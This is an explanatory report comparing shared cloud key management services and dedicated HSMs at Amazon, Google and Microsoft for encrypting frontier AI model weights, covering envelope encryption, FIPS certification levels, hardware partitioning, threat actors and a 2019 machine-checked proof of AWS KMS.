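# Shared Cloud Key Services and Dedicated HSMs for Protecting Frontier Model Weights

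## What does a cloud key service do for encrypted model weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and a very large model may have a trillion or more. Anyone who copies the weight files of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can run it on other machines without paying for the training and without the safeguards the developer built around it. Developers therefore encrypt the files, so that they have to keep secret only a key, typically 32 bytes long, instead of terabytes of data on every disk that holds them.

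A developer that rents its computers from a public cloud can leave the key to its encrypted weights with the provider's key management service (KMS), which stores keys and uses them on request. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell one. The service keeps keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that create, store and use keys without releasing them in readable form. In a shared key service, one set of HSMs serves many customers. The three companies also offer dedicated HSMs, which give a customer sole use of a device or an isolated part of one. These are usually called "single-tenant", a label that covers several rather different arrangements.

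An HSM, whether shared or dedicated, performs one brief operation each time a server loads the model, and most of the weights' path from disk to accelerator chip lies outside it. Choosing between a shared cloud key service and a dedicated HSM therefore does not determine how safe the weights are.

### Data keys and wrapping keys

The HSM behind the shared key service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, is a standalone appliance with a 25-gigabit network port and no maintenance cover, and its case is its security boundary, according to AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024). The device holds keys only in volatile memory and erases them as soon as it detects physical tampering, according to *Certificate #4884* (2024), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued for this model. For long-term storage, AWS keeps customers' keys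 in encrypted form outside the HSMs. AWS explains that when a request arrives, an HSM decrypts the key it needs inside its own memory for the few milliseconds the operation takes.

Model weights are never sent to the key service. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. AWS limits direct encryption under a key in its service to pieces of less than 4 kilobytes, so encrypting this model would take about 500 million requests, and decrypting it would take another 500 million each time a cluster loaded it. Google's limit of 64 kibibytes per request would reduce the count to about 30 million. Google set this limit because it designed the service for managing keys, according to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*.

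Providers get around the size problem with two layers of keys, which they call envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weight files, on an ordinary server outside any HSM. A wrapping key, which stays in the care of the HSMs, encrypts the data key. To wrap a data key is to have the HSM encrypt it, and to unwrap it is to have the HSM decrypt it so that a server can use it. (Google's own names for the pair are "data encryption key" and "key encryption key".)

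To store a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, a developer's software generates a new data key, encrypts the files with it and has the key service wrap the data key. The software then discards the readable copy of the key and stores the wrapped one next to the files. Google Cloud recommends a new data key for every write. It also recommends the AES cipher with a 256-bit key in Galois/Counter Mode, which hides the file's contents and reveals any change to the encrypted file.

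One wrapping key can encrypt any number of data keys. A thief who has the encrypted files and one data key can read one checkpoint, but a thief who has the files and can use the wrapping key at will can read every checkpoint it protects. The argument about shared and dedicated hardware therefore concerns the wrapping key. The data key spends time outside the HSM in readable form from the day it is created. Even when the key service generates it, as AWS's can, the service has to release it to the customer's server, because a data key that could not leave would be useless for encrypting anything large.

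### From storage to accelerator memory

In Amazon's shared service, whose layout AWS documents in some detail, loading a checkpoint goes like this:

1. A server in the developer's cluster fetches the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped data key from storage. Someone who copied both at this stage would have nothing readable.
2. The server sends the wrapped data key to the key service. It signs the request with its cloud credentials and sends it over TLS, the protocol that also protects ordinary web traffic. The weights stay where they are.
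3. A front-end host, one of the servers that AWS runs between its customers and the HSMs, receives the request. It authenticates the caller and checks two sets of rules: the developer's general access permissions and the policy attached to that particular wrapping key. If either check fails, the load stops here.
4. The host sends a command to an HSM over AWS's internal network, signed with the host's own key. The HSM verifies the host's signature. It has no direct contact with the customer.
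5. The HSM decrypts the wrapping key in its memory and uses it to unwrap the data key.
6. The readable data key travels back to the developer's server. Because the customer's TLS connection ends at the front-end host, the reply passes through that host on the way. AWS records the request in a log that the developer can inspect.
7. The server decrypts the weight files with the data key and copies the readable weights into the memory of the accelerators, the specialized chips that run the model.

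Google's service works the same way from the customer's side. Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS* describes how the company's encryption library, Tink, extracts the wrapped key from the stored file, sends only that key to the key service for decryption, and then decrypts the data locally.

The HSM no longer protects the data key or the weights once the key leaves it for the server. TLS protects the key in transit, but the server then holds first the key and then the decrypted weights in its own memory, where an intruder with enough control of the machine can copy them. The data key is only 32 bytes, small enough to send out in network traffic without attracting attention, and it decrypts any copy of that checkpoint the thief can find. Disabling the wrapping key afterwards does not help, because decrypting with a stolen data key requires no further call to the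 service. The developer would have to re-encrypt the files under a new data key, and even that would not help if the thief had already copied the old files. An intruder who can read the weights directly from accelerator memory does not need the key.

A dedicated HSM changes who controls access to the device, who administers it and which other customers, if any, share it, but it leaves the developer's server as exposed as before. Some defenses work on the server itself, notably enclaves, which are areas of a processor whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the machine and its administrators. A developer can combine these defenses with a shared or dedicated HSM.

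### What a FIPS level certifies

AWS advertises the HSMs in its shared service as validated at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. This standard, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), is mandatory for US federal agencies and optional for private companies. A module is the device or software that does the cryptography, within a boundary that its maker must define. The standard has four levels and covers eleven areas of a module's design, from its physical casing to its self-tests. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) describes how modules are validated. The maker hires an accredited laboratory to test the module. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which run the program jointly, then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate.

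The levels differ most visibly in three of the areas. The table summarizes these differences, based on a one-page overview by the testing laboratory atsec (2019).

| Level | Physical protection | Authentication of those who operate the module | Keys that people enter or take out by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Separate roles only | Readable form allowed |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering; opaque cover | By role or by individual identity | Readable form allowed |
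| 3 | Detection of, and response to, opened covers and doors; strong enclosure; protection from probing | By individual identity | Encrypted, over a trusted channel, or split among several people |
| 4 | Detection and response across the whole enclosure; protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults | Multi-factor | As at Level 3 |

Level 3 is therefore a meaningful claim about the HSM itself. Someone who steals it and pries it open should find that it has erased its keys. But the claim is narrower than it sounds, as the authentication column shows. A Level 3 module has to identify each of its operators individually. According to AWS, the operators of the HSM in Amazon's shared service are AWS's front-end hosts, a set of internal coordinating hosts, and AWS employees in an administrator role. The customer is not an operator. A laboratory can confirm that the HSM obeys only commands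 with a valid signature, but the test does not cover whether the front-end host was right to accept the customer's request, how the staff behave, or the server that receives the data key. NIST warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and leaves it to whoever runs the module to make sure that the protection is adequate for the owner of the data.

Amazon's certificate has limits. NIST lists three areas as not applicable, including non-invasive security, which concerns attacks that infer a key from outside the case, for instance from the device's power use. The certificate is therefore not evidence for or against resistance to such attacks. It also gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module, including any wrapping key that a developer makes and imports. It covers one hardware version with one firmware version.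 NIST issued it in November 2024 as an interim validation with a sunset date of November 17, 2026. AWS had newer firmware in testing by late May 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry* (2026), a record in a public database of certifications. A buyer who relies on the certified level after the sunset date should check which certificate applies.

The FIPS 140 level also doesn't help anyone choose between shared and dedicated hardware, at least at Amazon. AWS lists Level 3 for both its shared key service and its dedicated product, CloudHSM, though some CloudHSM devices are certified under the older FIPS 140-2. NIST scheduled all FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list in September 2026, but it still supports using those modules in existing systems (*FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*).

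### Who might want the key

RAND, a US research institute, has studied the theft of model weights in far more detail than a comparison of key storage needs. Its report, written with the head of the security company Irregular, identified 38 distinct attack vectors and rated attackers from opportunistic criminals up to well-funded state operations, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. For the question of where the wrapping key should live, it is more useful to sort attackers by where they start:

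- Another cloud customer rents from the same provider and sends requests to the same key service. This attacker has to break the separation between customers, either in the front-end software or in the HSM.
- The operator's staff run the key service or its hardware. (The operator is the cloud provider together with these people.) They can reach machines and administrative functions that no customer sees.
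- Someone with physical access to the data center, such as a technician or an intruder, can touch the HSM. The same person may be able to touch the servers and accelerators that hold the readable weights.
- An outsider with stolen credentials sends a request that looks the same as a legitimate one. If the credentials carry permission to unwrap and no other condition blocks the request, the service unwraps the data key and logs the event as normal use.
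- The developer's own insider already has permission to load the weights, or to change the list of those who do.
- A government that compels the provider can demand whatever the provider is technically able to hand over, perhaps under an order that forbids it to tell the customer.

The outsider with stolen credentials and the developer's insider have no reason to attack an HSM, because they can send it ordinary decryption requests. The attackers for whom it could plausibly matter who owns and administers the HSM are another customer, the operator's staff, and a government acting through the operator.

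### The operator as investor and competitor

A frontier AI developer's cloud provider may also be its investor and competitor, whereas most businesses use providers that have little use for their data. In the filing for its November 2026 public offering, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company afterwards and Google 13.7%, in shares that generally carry no vote (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic wrote in the filing that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." OpenAI's GPT models also reach customers through all three companies' clouds (City AM, *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*).

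These ties give the providers reasons both to take Anthropic's weights and to protect them. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic while selling AI that competes with it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*), and a competitor could learn a good deal from its weights. But their stakes were together worth over $300 billion at the offering price, and would lose value if a theft damaged Anthropic. The providers also take fees on sales through cloud marketplaces, which brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. A provider caught reading customers' keys would also put the rest of its cloud business at risk. Self-interest probably restrains Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies, but it does much less to restrain an employee who has been bribed or threatened, and it gives no protection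 against a court order.

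## What does "single-tenant" mean in each product?

At Google and Microsoft, "single-tenant" can mean that a customer has its own partition rather than a whole machine. A partition is an isolated section of one physical HSM with its own keys and credentials. Other customers can have partitions in the same device, so a developer that buys a dedicated HSM to separate itself from them may still share a circuit board with them.

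Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell ten main arrangements for holding a wrapping key. The table orders them by the hardware a customer has to itself.

| Product | What the customer has to itself | Interface | Current certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | No hardware | AWS KMS | FIPS 140-3 Level 3, #4884 (interim, sunset date November 17, 2026) |
| Azure Key Vault Standard | No hardware; keys in software | Azure Key Vault | No HSM to certify |
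| Azure Key Vault Premium | No hardware | Azure Key Vault | FIPS 140-3 Level 3, through Marvell |
| Google multi-tenant Cloud HSM | No hardware | Google Cloud KMS | Not named in Google's overview |
| Google single-tenant Cloud HSM | A cluster of partitions | Google Cloud KMS | Not named in Google's overview |
| Azure Managed HSM | Three partitions, three enclaves | Managed HSM, through the customer's own enclaves | FIPS 140-3 Level 3, through Marvell |
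| Azure Cloud HSM | A cluster, probably of partitions | Direct connection from the customer's virtual network | FIPS 140-3 Level 3, through Marvell |
| AWS CloudHSM | A cluster, probably of partitions | Standard cryptographic programming interfaces | FIPS 140-3 Level 3, #4703, to June 5, 2029; older instances historical |
| AWS CloudHSM key store | The same CloudHSM cluster | AWS KMS | As for CloudHSM |
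| Google Bare Metal HSM | Whole devices that the customer bought | The device's own | Depends on the device |

Customers of the first four products do not reserve any hardware. AWS's *Key stores* describes the hardware behind AWS KMS as a "tenant-agnostic fleet", meaning that no HSM in it belongs to a particular customer. Google's multi-tenant Cloud HSM is also a shared fleet. Microsoft sells Azure Key Vault in two tiers, and only the Premium tier keeps customers' keys in HSMs. A developer that puts its wrapping key in the Standard tier gets only software protection.

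With Bare Metal HSM, the customer buys the devices and Google houses them in its facilities. AWS's external key store goes further by keeping the HSM outside Amazon's cloud, with AWS KMS forwarding requests to it through a proxy. AWS recommends against this unless the customer has an explicit and unchangeable requirement to keep keys outside AWS.

Many buyers probably picture an arrangement between these two extremes, in which the provider owns a whole device and reserves it for one customer. Of the ten products, only AWS CloudHSM and Azure Cloud HSM could fit that description, and the evidence suggests that neither does.

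### Partitions on a shared card

The clearest public account of a partition is in the security policy for the FIPS validation of Marvell's current HSM, the LS2 (Marvell, 2026). Marvell is a US chip company whose HSMs are used in several of these products. The LS2 is a card that plugs into an ordinary server. It holds up to 42 partitions, one of which is a master partition for creating, changing and deleting the others, so one card can serve up to 41 customers.

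Each partition has its own key storage, policies, list of users and share of the card's cryptographic resources. The card can also present itself to the server as up to 64 separate devices, so a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others) can connect to one partition as if it had its own card. Marvell therefore treats each partition as a virtual HSM. This usage explains much of the confusion over "single-tenant", because a provider can truthfully tell forty customers that each has its own HSM while all forty use the same card.

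The card's firmware keeps the partitions apart, but how much else a customer has to trust depends on how the provider sets up the card. Marvell supports two kinds of connection and lets whoever deploys the card choose between them. The basic kind relies on the host server's operating system to keep applications separate, and the HSM checks little more than a random session number that it issued at login. With the encrypted kind, an application opens a TLS connection that ends inside the card, and it can verify from a certificate that it has reached the right partition. The laboratory's tests did not cover the host server, so two products that use identical cards with identical certifications can differ in how well they separate their customers.

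According to Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM*, an Azure Managed HSM customer gets a "pool" of three partitions. The partitions are on cards in three servers, each in a separate rack, so that one failed power unit or network switch cannot disable the whole pool. When a customer orders a pool, Microsoft's control software looks for three servers with free space on their cards. Each card can hold dozens of partitions, so a customer could share each of its three cards with a different set of customers.

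Microsoft also reserves an enclave for the customer in front of each of the three partitions. The enclave handles the customer's TLS connections, requests and access rules. The servers run no customer workloads, so another customer on the same card cannot rent a virtual machine on the host and attack from there. It would have to find a flaw it could reach through the commands its own enclave accepts, which leaves far fewer ways to attack.

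Google's single-tenant Cloud HSM has been generally available since December 17, 2025. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* defines an instance as a dedicated cluster of partitions, spread over several HSMs in several zones of one region. (A zone is a part of a region meant to fail independently of the rest.) Google Cloud says cryptography isolates each partition from the others on the same HSM, so an HSM may hold other partitions too. The redundancy is the same as in the multi-tenant service. The customer gains partitions that hold no one else's keys, and the power to grant or withdraw Google's access to them through quorum approval. The customer can also manage wrapping keys that let it export other keys in encrypted form, for instance to a different cloud.

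Less is public about Azure Cloud HSM, Microsoft's newer dedicated product. Converge Digest's *Marvell Secures Microsoft Azure Cloud HSM with LiquidSecurity* describes it as single-tenant clusters on Marvell cards that can each manage up to 100,000 key pairs and perform over a million operations per second. It also reports that the cards let Microsoft scale the service more efficiently than server-sized HSMs would. That advantage makes most sense if several customers share a card, since almost no single customer needs a million operations per second.

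### Is an AWS CloudHSM instance a whole card?

AWS sells CloudHSM by the instance, and customers group instances into clusters. AWS calls the instances single-tenant and says the customer owns and manages them. Tutorials Dojo, a training site for cloud certifications, takes this to mean that customers do not share hardware, writing in *AWS CloudHSM* that the buyer has "dedicated access to the HSM hardware". AWS's own wording does not establish this, because "HSM" can mean a card or a partition.

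The certificates AWS lists show that both generations of CloudHSM run on hardware Marvell designed for sharing. For the current instance type, hsm2m.medium, AWS lists certificate #4703. NIST's *Certificate #4703* covers the Marvell LS2 family, whose cards hold up to 42 partitions. For the older type, hsm1.medium, AWS lists a certificate for an earlier Marvell card, which divides into as many as 32 isolated partitions, according to NIST's *Certificate #4218*.

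This shows that AWS could put many customers on one card, but not that it does. Marvell's security policy does not mention AWS, and AWS's compliance page for CloudHSM does not list the number of instances per card. Marvell also sells versions of the LS2 limited to 50% or 75% of full capacity, so a provider could give each customer its own lower-capacity card.

An instance is still more likely to be a partition than a full card. Reserving a full card for each instance would leave nearly all of the card's capacity idle, and a customer who wants redundancy needs at least two instances. AWS also describes key stores backed by CloudHSM as suitable only for low request rates, which would be odd if each instance could perform a million operations per second. This last clue is weak, because the bottleneck could be in the software between AWS KMS and the cluster. A developer whose case for CloudHSM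 depends on not sharing a card with other customers should assume that an instance is a partition until AWS confirms otherwise in writing.

Even if a customer had sole use of a card, someone else could control it. Every LS2 has a master partition, and whoever holds its credentials can create and delete the other partitions. In Azure Managed HSM, Microsoft holds those credentials, and its software takes ownership of each card before any customer uses it.

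### Shared software in front of a dedicated key

A customer with a dedicated HSM may still reach it through shared systems. In the shared Amazon service, an attacker who took over a front-end host could ask the HSM to unwrap keys without having to defeat its defenses. A developer comparing dedicated products should therefore check what lies between its servers and its HSM partition, which varies more between products than the hardware does.

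AWS CloudHSM customers connect to their cluster directly. According to Tutorials Dojo, the instances are inside the customer's own virtual network, and software can call them through PKCS #11, the Java Cryptography Extensions or Microsoft's CNG, which are standard HSM interfaces. The request and the returned data key don't pass through any AWS KMS host, but the developer has to write and maintain its own unwrapping service, including the access rules that AWS KMS would otherwise enforce.

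A CloudHSM key store removes most of that work by letting the developer's server call AWS KMS, which forwards the request to the customer's cluster. The wrapping key stays in the dedicated HSMs, but AWS KMS returns the reply to the server, so the readable data key passes through Amazon's shared software, as it does in the ordinary service. The key store also supports only symmetric encryption keys and does not offer automatic rotation, copies in other regions or imported keys. Symmetric keys are enough for wrapping data keys, so these limits are inconvenient for a developer protecting weights but seldom rule the product out.

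AWS discourages most customers from using custom key stores, its term for key stores backed by CloudHSM or by an outside system. It says they are no more secure than the standard key store and recommends them only where a regulation explicitly demands a single-tenant HSM or one that the customer controls outside AWS. Amazon earns money from either choice, so the advice is probably sincere. But it rests on Amazon's assurance that no employee can retrieve or use a customer's keys in the standard service. A developer that wants a dedicated HSM in case that assurance fails will not be persuaded, although a CloudHSM key store gives it only part of what it wants, because requests still pass through AWS KMS.

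Google's product resembles the key store in this respect. Google Cloud promises that developers can use single-tenant keys like any other Cloud HSM keys, without changing their code. This is convenient for a company that already has a working system for loading weights, but it also means that requests arrive through the same Cloud KMS interface that other customers use. Quorum approval applies to administrative steps, such as disabling the instance or replacing an administrator's key, but not to individual unwraps. If software in the shared interface wrongly accepted a request, it could probably obtain an unwrap from a dedicated partition as easily as from a shared one.

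Among the provider-run services, Azure Managed HSM comes closest to giving each customer a separate route. The customer's TLS connection ends inside an enclave that handles only that customer's requests, so the customer doesn't depend on a program that holds many customers' requests in memory at once. Only the code in that enclave has the credentials for the customer's partition. Microsoft writes that code, so customers still depend on Microsoft to get it right. Azure Cloud HSM, like CloudHSM, connects the customer's virtual network directly to the cluster.

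### One vendor behind several clouds

Amazon uses its own hardware for AWS KMS. Marvell supplies the HSMs for nearly all of Amazon's and Microsoft's other services, including both generations of CloudHSM and the new Azure Cloud HSM. StorageNewsletter quotes Soumya Subramanian, a Microsoft vice president for cloud security engineering, as saying that Marvell's LiquidSecurity HSMs power both Azure Key Vault and Managed HSM. Google's overview of its single-tenant service does not name a manufacturer.

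At Microsoft, moving a wrapping key from the shared Premium tier to a dedicated pool greatly changes access to the key but leaves the underlying hardware much the same. A flaw in Marvell's firmware that let one partition read another's keys could therefore affect customers of both. At Amazon, moving from AWS KMS to CloudHSM changes the manufacturer, so the developer relies on Marvell's HSM design instead of Amazon's. No public evidence shows which design is better.

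The overlap matters most to a developer that stores weights in two clouds. Such a developer might choose dedicated HSMs in both, expecting that no single failure could expose every copy. With CloudHSM at Amazon and Managed HSM at Microsoft, both wrapping keys would depend on one company's firmware and on how carefully that company releases it. Pairing AWS KMS with Managed HSM would give more variety in firmware, even though AWS KMS is a shared service.

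Services that use Marvell cards do not necessarily share the same flaws, because a bug in one firmware version may be absent from another. Marvell has at least two families of card in circulation, with different firmware, and versions also differ within a family. NIST originally certified the LS2 with firmware 10.02, while Marvell's security policy of August 2026 covers version 10.23. Amazon and Microsoft also hold separate credentials for their own cards, so an employee of one gains no access to keys at the other. When one of these large buyers finds a defect, Marvell can send the fix to all of them.

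### Certificates after September 2026

Older guides often give a simpler reason to choose CloudHSM, which is that it reaches Level 3 of the FIPS standard while AWS KMS reaches only Level 2. Tutorials Dojo still describes AWS KMS as "generally Level 2". This was once true, as NIST rated an earlier version of the AWS KMS hardware Level 2 overall in *Certificate #4177*. That version reached Level 3 in four areas, including physical security and operator authentication, but a module's overall level is that of its weakest area.

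AWS upgraded the service to Level 3 in May 2023. By then it had installed the new HSMs in all its commercial regions, including those for the US government, according to AWS (2023). FIPS validation does not extend to its two regions in China, so AWS uses HSMs there that a Chinese regulator has certified. NIST's *Certificate #4523* records the upgrade under FIPS 140-2, and the later certificate #4884 gives the service Level 3 under the newer FIPS 140-3. AWS acknowledged in 2025 that customers who needed Level 3 used to have to use CloudHSM. Needing Level 3 is no longer a reason for a developer to choose CloudHSM.

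The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to NIST's historical list on September 21, 2026 (Ivezic, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, 2026). Both older AWS KMS certificates, #4177 and #4523, had that sunset date, but AWS KMS kept its Level 3 status because it already had the newer certificate. The older CloudHSM instances had lost their Level 3 status on January 4, and AWS recommends that customers move to the current type. The family of cards in those older instances also holds a FIPS 140-3 validation that runs to May 2029 (NIST, *Certificate #4700*), but AWS does not list that certificate for them. Historical status does not change the hardware, but it matters to a developer that sells to the US government or has promised its customers a current validation.

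Microsoft's products appear to be unaffected. Microsoft describes the cards in Azure Managed HSM as validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, though the same document later still cites FIPS 140-2 for their physical security. Google's overview of its single-tenant service gives no certificate number, so a customer should ask Google for one and look it up.

AWS KMS has the least settled certificate of the group, because its interim validation had a sunset date in November. NIST's *Caveats* explains that an accredited laboratory has fully tested a module with this status, but government reviewers have checked the report only for completeness. If the maker files a follow-up report before the sunset date, the certificate stays active until the reviewers finish reviewing that report. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) showed three AWS KMS submissions on November 30, two under review and one waiting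 for AWS or its laboratory to resubmit. NIST does not link any of them to certificate #4884, but one is probably the follow-up, in which case the certificate remains active.

CloudHSM has the steadier validation. It is a full validation that runs to June 2029, and NIST has updated it three times, most recently in February 2026, according to sec-certs' *Marvell LS2 HSM Family*. It applies only in the HSM's approved mode, which restricts the HSM to algorithms that the standard permits. AWS also lets customers create clusters outside that mode, and a developer that creates one gets the same card without the certified configuration. The mode that other customers on the card choose does not affect the developer, because each partition on an LS2 has its own mode setting.

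## How does a shared key service keep customers' keys apart?

A dedicated HSM separates customers with partitions, which its own firmware enforces. AWS KMS and Google's multi-tenant Cloud HSM have no such boundary between customers. Any HSM that serves a region can use the key of any customer there. Instead, these services encrypt stored keys so that they are useless outside the provider's HSMs, which protects against a thief who copies them. A permission check on the provider's servers also decides which requests reach an HSM, and only this check stops one customer from using another's key through the service.

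### The domain in AWS KMS

AWS organizes its key service into domains, each made up of servers, HSMs and authorized staff in one region. Every HSM in a domain holds the same domain state. AWS's *Domains and domain state* lists five parts of this state: a name, a list of the member HSMs with their public keys, a list of the hosts and employees who may send commands, the signatures each command needs, and the domain keys.

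All the HSMs in the domain share a set of 256-bit symmetric domain keys, one of which is active at any time. When a developer creates a wrapping key, an HSM generates a random 256-bit root key, encrypts it under the active domain key and returns the encrypted copy, which AWS writes to durable storage. To use the key later, a front-end host sends the encrypted copy back to an HSM in the domain, together with the data to decrypt.

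At Amazon, the wrapping key is therefore a small hierarchy of keys. According to AWS's *Keys*, the HSM derives a second 256-bit key from the root key, using a standard function built on the SHA-256 hash, and encrypts the data key with this derived key instead of using the root key directly. The chain above a checkpoint is then the domain key, the root key, the derived key and the data key. All customers share the domain key but none of the others. The data key is the only one of the four that ever leaves the HSMs in readable form.

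AWS replaces the active domain key every day and re-encrypts all customers' stored root keys under the new one. A thief with yesterday's domain key could not use it to decrypt a copy of the key database made next week. But the rotation doesn't change the root keys themselves, so a thief who copied the domain key and the database on the same day could still decrypt everything that customers had wrapped under those root keys.

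The HSMs do not communicate with one another, so AWS needs a safe way to give a new one the domain keys. Several employees sign a command to change the list of member HSMs. An existing HSM then produces a signed file, the domain token, containing the domain keys encrypted for the members on the new list. AWS's internal coordinating hosts deliver the token to the HSMs, and each HSM verifies it before decrypting the keys.

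If an attacker added their own device to the member list, it would receive the domain keys with the next token. If the attacker also had a copy of the key database, they could decrypt the keys of every customer in the domain offline, without leaving an entry in any customer's request log. The signature rules are meant to prevent this, and a formal proof from 2019 shows that they do under certain assumptions.

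### Who checks the customer's permission?

In AWS KMS, a front-end host checks that the customer may use the key, and an HSM checks that the command comes from a genuine front-end host.

AWS's *Internal communication security* describes how a host opens an encrypted session before it can send commands that use customers' keys. The host signs a new public key and sends it to an HSM. The HSM checks the signature against its list of authorized hosts and replies with a signed public key of its own, and the two derive a shared secret. The HSM uses the secret to send the host a session key. It also sends a second copy of that key, encrypted under the domain key, which the host attaches to each later command. Every HSM in the domain can decrypt this copy, so the host can switch to a different HSM without opening a new session. The session expires after a set period.

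These sessions stop an intruder on Amazon's internal network from reading data keys in transit or posing as a host, but they give the HSM no information about the customer. According to AWS, the inputs to the HSM's decrypt command are the customer's encrypted root key, the ciphertext and a public key that can protect the reply. The list doesn't include the customer's identity or the key's policy, but it covers mainly keys and ciphertexts, so it may omit other fields. Still, AWS consistently says that the hosts handle authorization. If a host wrongly accepted one customer's request to use another's key, the HSM would probably carry it out.

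Amazon could not fix this by tying each key to the account that created it, because AWS lets customers share keys with users in other accounts. A developer may need to do this if, for example, it trains models in one account and serves them from another. The host therefore has to check the policy attached to the key, the account's general permissions and any grants, which are separate permissions for using a particular key. A developer that makes a mistake in one of these rules can also give an outsider access to its wrapping key, even if all of Amazon's software works as designed.

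AWS KMS also lets a caller that wraps a data key supply an encryption context, a set of names and values such as the project and checkpoint the key belongs to. The cipher binds the context to the wrapped key, so unwrapping fails unless the caller supplies exactly the same context. AWS says a grant can also require the context to match or include particular values. A developer could use this to keep all its models' data keys under one wrapping key and let its serving cluster unwrap only those for released models.

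However, the context is not secret. An attacker who got past the permission check could supply the right values once they had found or guessed them. The context is more useful for limiting what each part of a developer's own system can unwrap than for keeping other customers out.

### Google's and Microsoft's shared services

Google's multi-tenant Cloud HSM has a similar design, with an extra layer of encryption. Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture*, last updated in October 2025, says both the multi-tenant and single-tenant services use Marvell LiquidSecurity HSMs. Marvell therefore supplies the HSMs in provider-run services at all three companies, and a developer that wants two clouds with different HSM designs would have to use AWS KMS for one of them. Google lists firmware version 3.4, though it may have updated the firmware since, and FIPS 140-2 certificate #4399, which will have moved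 to NIST's historical list with the others in September 2026.

Google divides these HSMs into partitions, which in the multi-tenant service separate locations rather than customers. Each regional partition contains a wrapping key that Google copies to a partition in every HSM in the region. HSMs elsewhere lack this key, so they cannot use the region's customer keys. Google also offers "multi-regions", groups of regions that share a separate wrapping key on the same hardware. All multi-tenant customers in a given location therefore depend on the same top-level key.

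When a developer creates a wrapping key, the HSM generates it and encrypts it under the regional wrapping key. The Cloud KMS software then encrypts the result again under its own hierarchy of keys and stores it in a database. An unwrap request removes these layers in turn:

1. A Google front-end server routes the request to a Cloud KMS server in the right location.
2. The Cloud KMS server verifies the caller's identity, permission and remaining quota. If any of these checks fails, the request never reaches an HSM.
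3. The server fetches the stored key and removes the outer layer of encryption with the Cloud KMS master key. The key is still unreadable, because the regional layer remains.
4. The server passes the partly unwrapped key and the data key to the Cloud HSM service, the only source from which the HSMs accept requests.
5. The HSM verifies that nobody has altered the customer's key or its attributes. It removes the last layer of encryption, unwraps the data key and returns it through Cloud KMS.

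The extra layer helps against a thief who extracts the regional wrapping key from an HSM and copies the key database, because the thief would still need the Cloud KMS master key. It helps much less against someone who controls a Cloud KMS server, since that server removes the outer layer in normal operation. Like Amazon, Google places the permission check in the software in front of the HSM. The HSM's own check in the last step would detect a tampered key, but not a request for an intact key from someone without permission to use it.

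Customers can also obtain an attestation for each key, signed by the HSM partition and backed by certificates from both Google and the manufacturer. It lets a developer verify that the hardware is genuine and that the key cannot leave it in readable form. The attestation does not restrict who may use the key, so it does not protect against an attacker who sends unwrap requests instead of trying to extract the key.

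The permission check also works differently when a Google service encrypts data for the customer. If a developer sets Cloud Storage to encrypt files automatically under its Cloud HSM key, Cloud KMS checks whether the storage service's account may use the key, not whether the person reading the file may. Anyone with permission to read the weights from storage therefore gets them decrypted, even without any permission on the key. A developer that wants the wrapping key to be a second barrier should encrypt the weights on its own servers before storing them.

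A single-tenant instance replaces the regional wrapping key with one that exists only on the customer's own partitions. The other steps, including the permission check in the shared Cloud KMS software, are the same.

Microsoft's Azure Key Vault Premium also keeps customers' keys on shared Marvell hardware. Microsoft promoted its 2025 upgrade to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 firmware as an improvement in security and compliance, but that validation does not establish how the service in front of the HSM separates customers. A developer considering Premium should ask Microsoft whether one top-level key protects many customers' stored keys, where in the request path the permission check happens, and whether the HSM can identify which customer each request is for.

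### What did the 2019 proof establish?

Amazon's design has unusually strong evidence behind it. *A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the protocol by which a domain manages its members and keys. Three of the paper's ten authors worked at AWS. The proof uses EasyCrypt, a program that checks each step of a cryptographic argument, so readers have to trust the program and the definitions but don't have to follow every step. The EasyCrypt code runs to about 15,000 lines, of which 500 describe the protocol.

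The model contains HSMs, front-end hosts and operators (the employees who sign changes to a domain). The attacker is a malicious insider who can bring in their own hosts and HSMs, hold the signing keys of dishonest operators, and insert, delete or alter messages between machines.

The main theorem compares the real protocol with an imaginary encryption service. To encrypt a message, the imaginary service encrypts a string of zeros of the same length and records the original in a private table. To decrypt, it looks up the original in the table. Its ciphertexts therefore reveal only the message's length. Almeida and colleagues proved that an attacker has almost no chance of telling the real protocol from the imaginary service, so the real ciphertexts also reveal essentially nothing but length.

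They also put a number on "almost no chance". The probability of breaking the protocol is less than

2 × [(o + h) × s + d × e + c + m + k]

Here o is the maximum number of human operators, h the number of HSMs and d the number of domain keys. The other letters are the probabilities of cryptographic failures: s for forging a signature, e for breaking encryption under a domain key, c for finding two inputs with the same hash, m for breaking the encryption used to send domain keys to several HSMs at once, and k for two signing keys coinciding by chance. All of these probabilities are negligible if the cryptography is sound. The bound grows only in proportion to the number of operators, HSMs and keys, so it stays small even when the service runs at a large scale.

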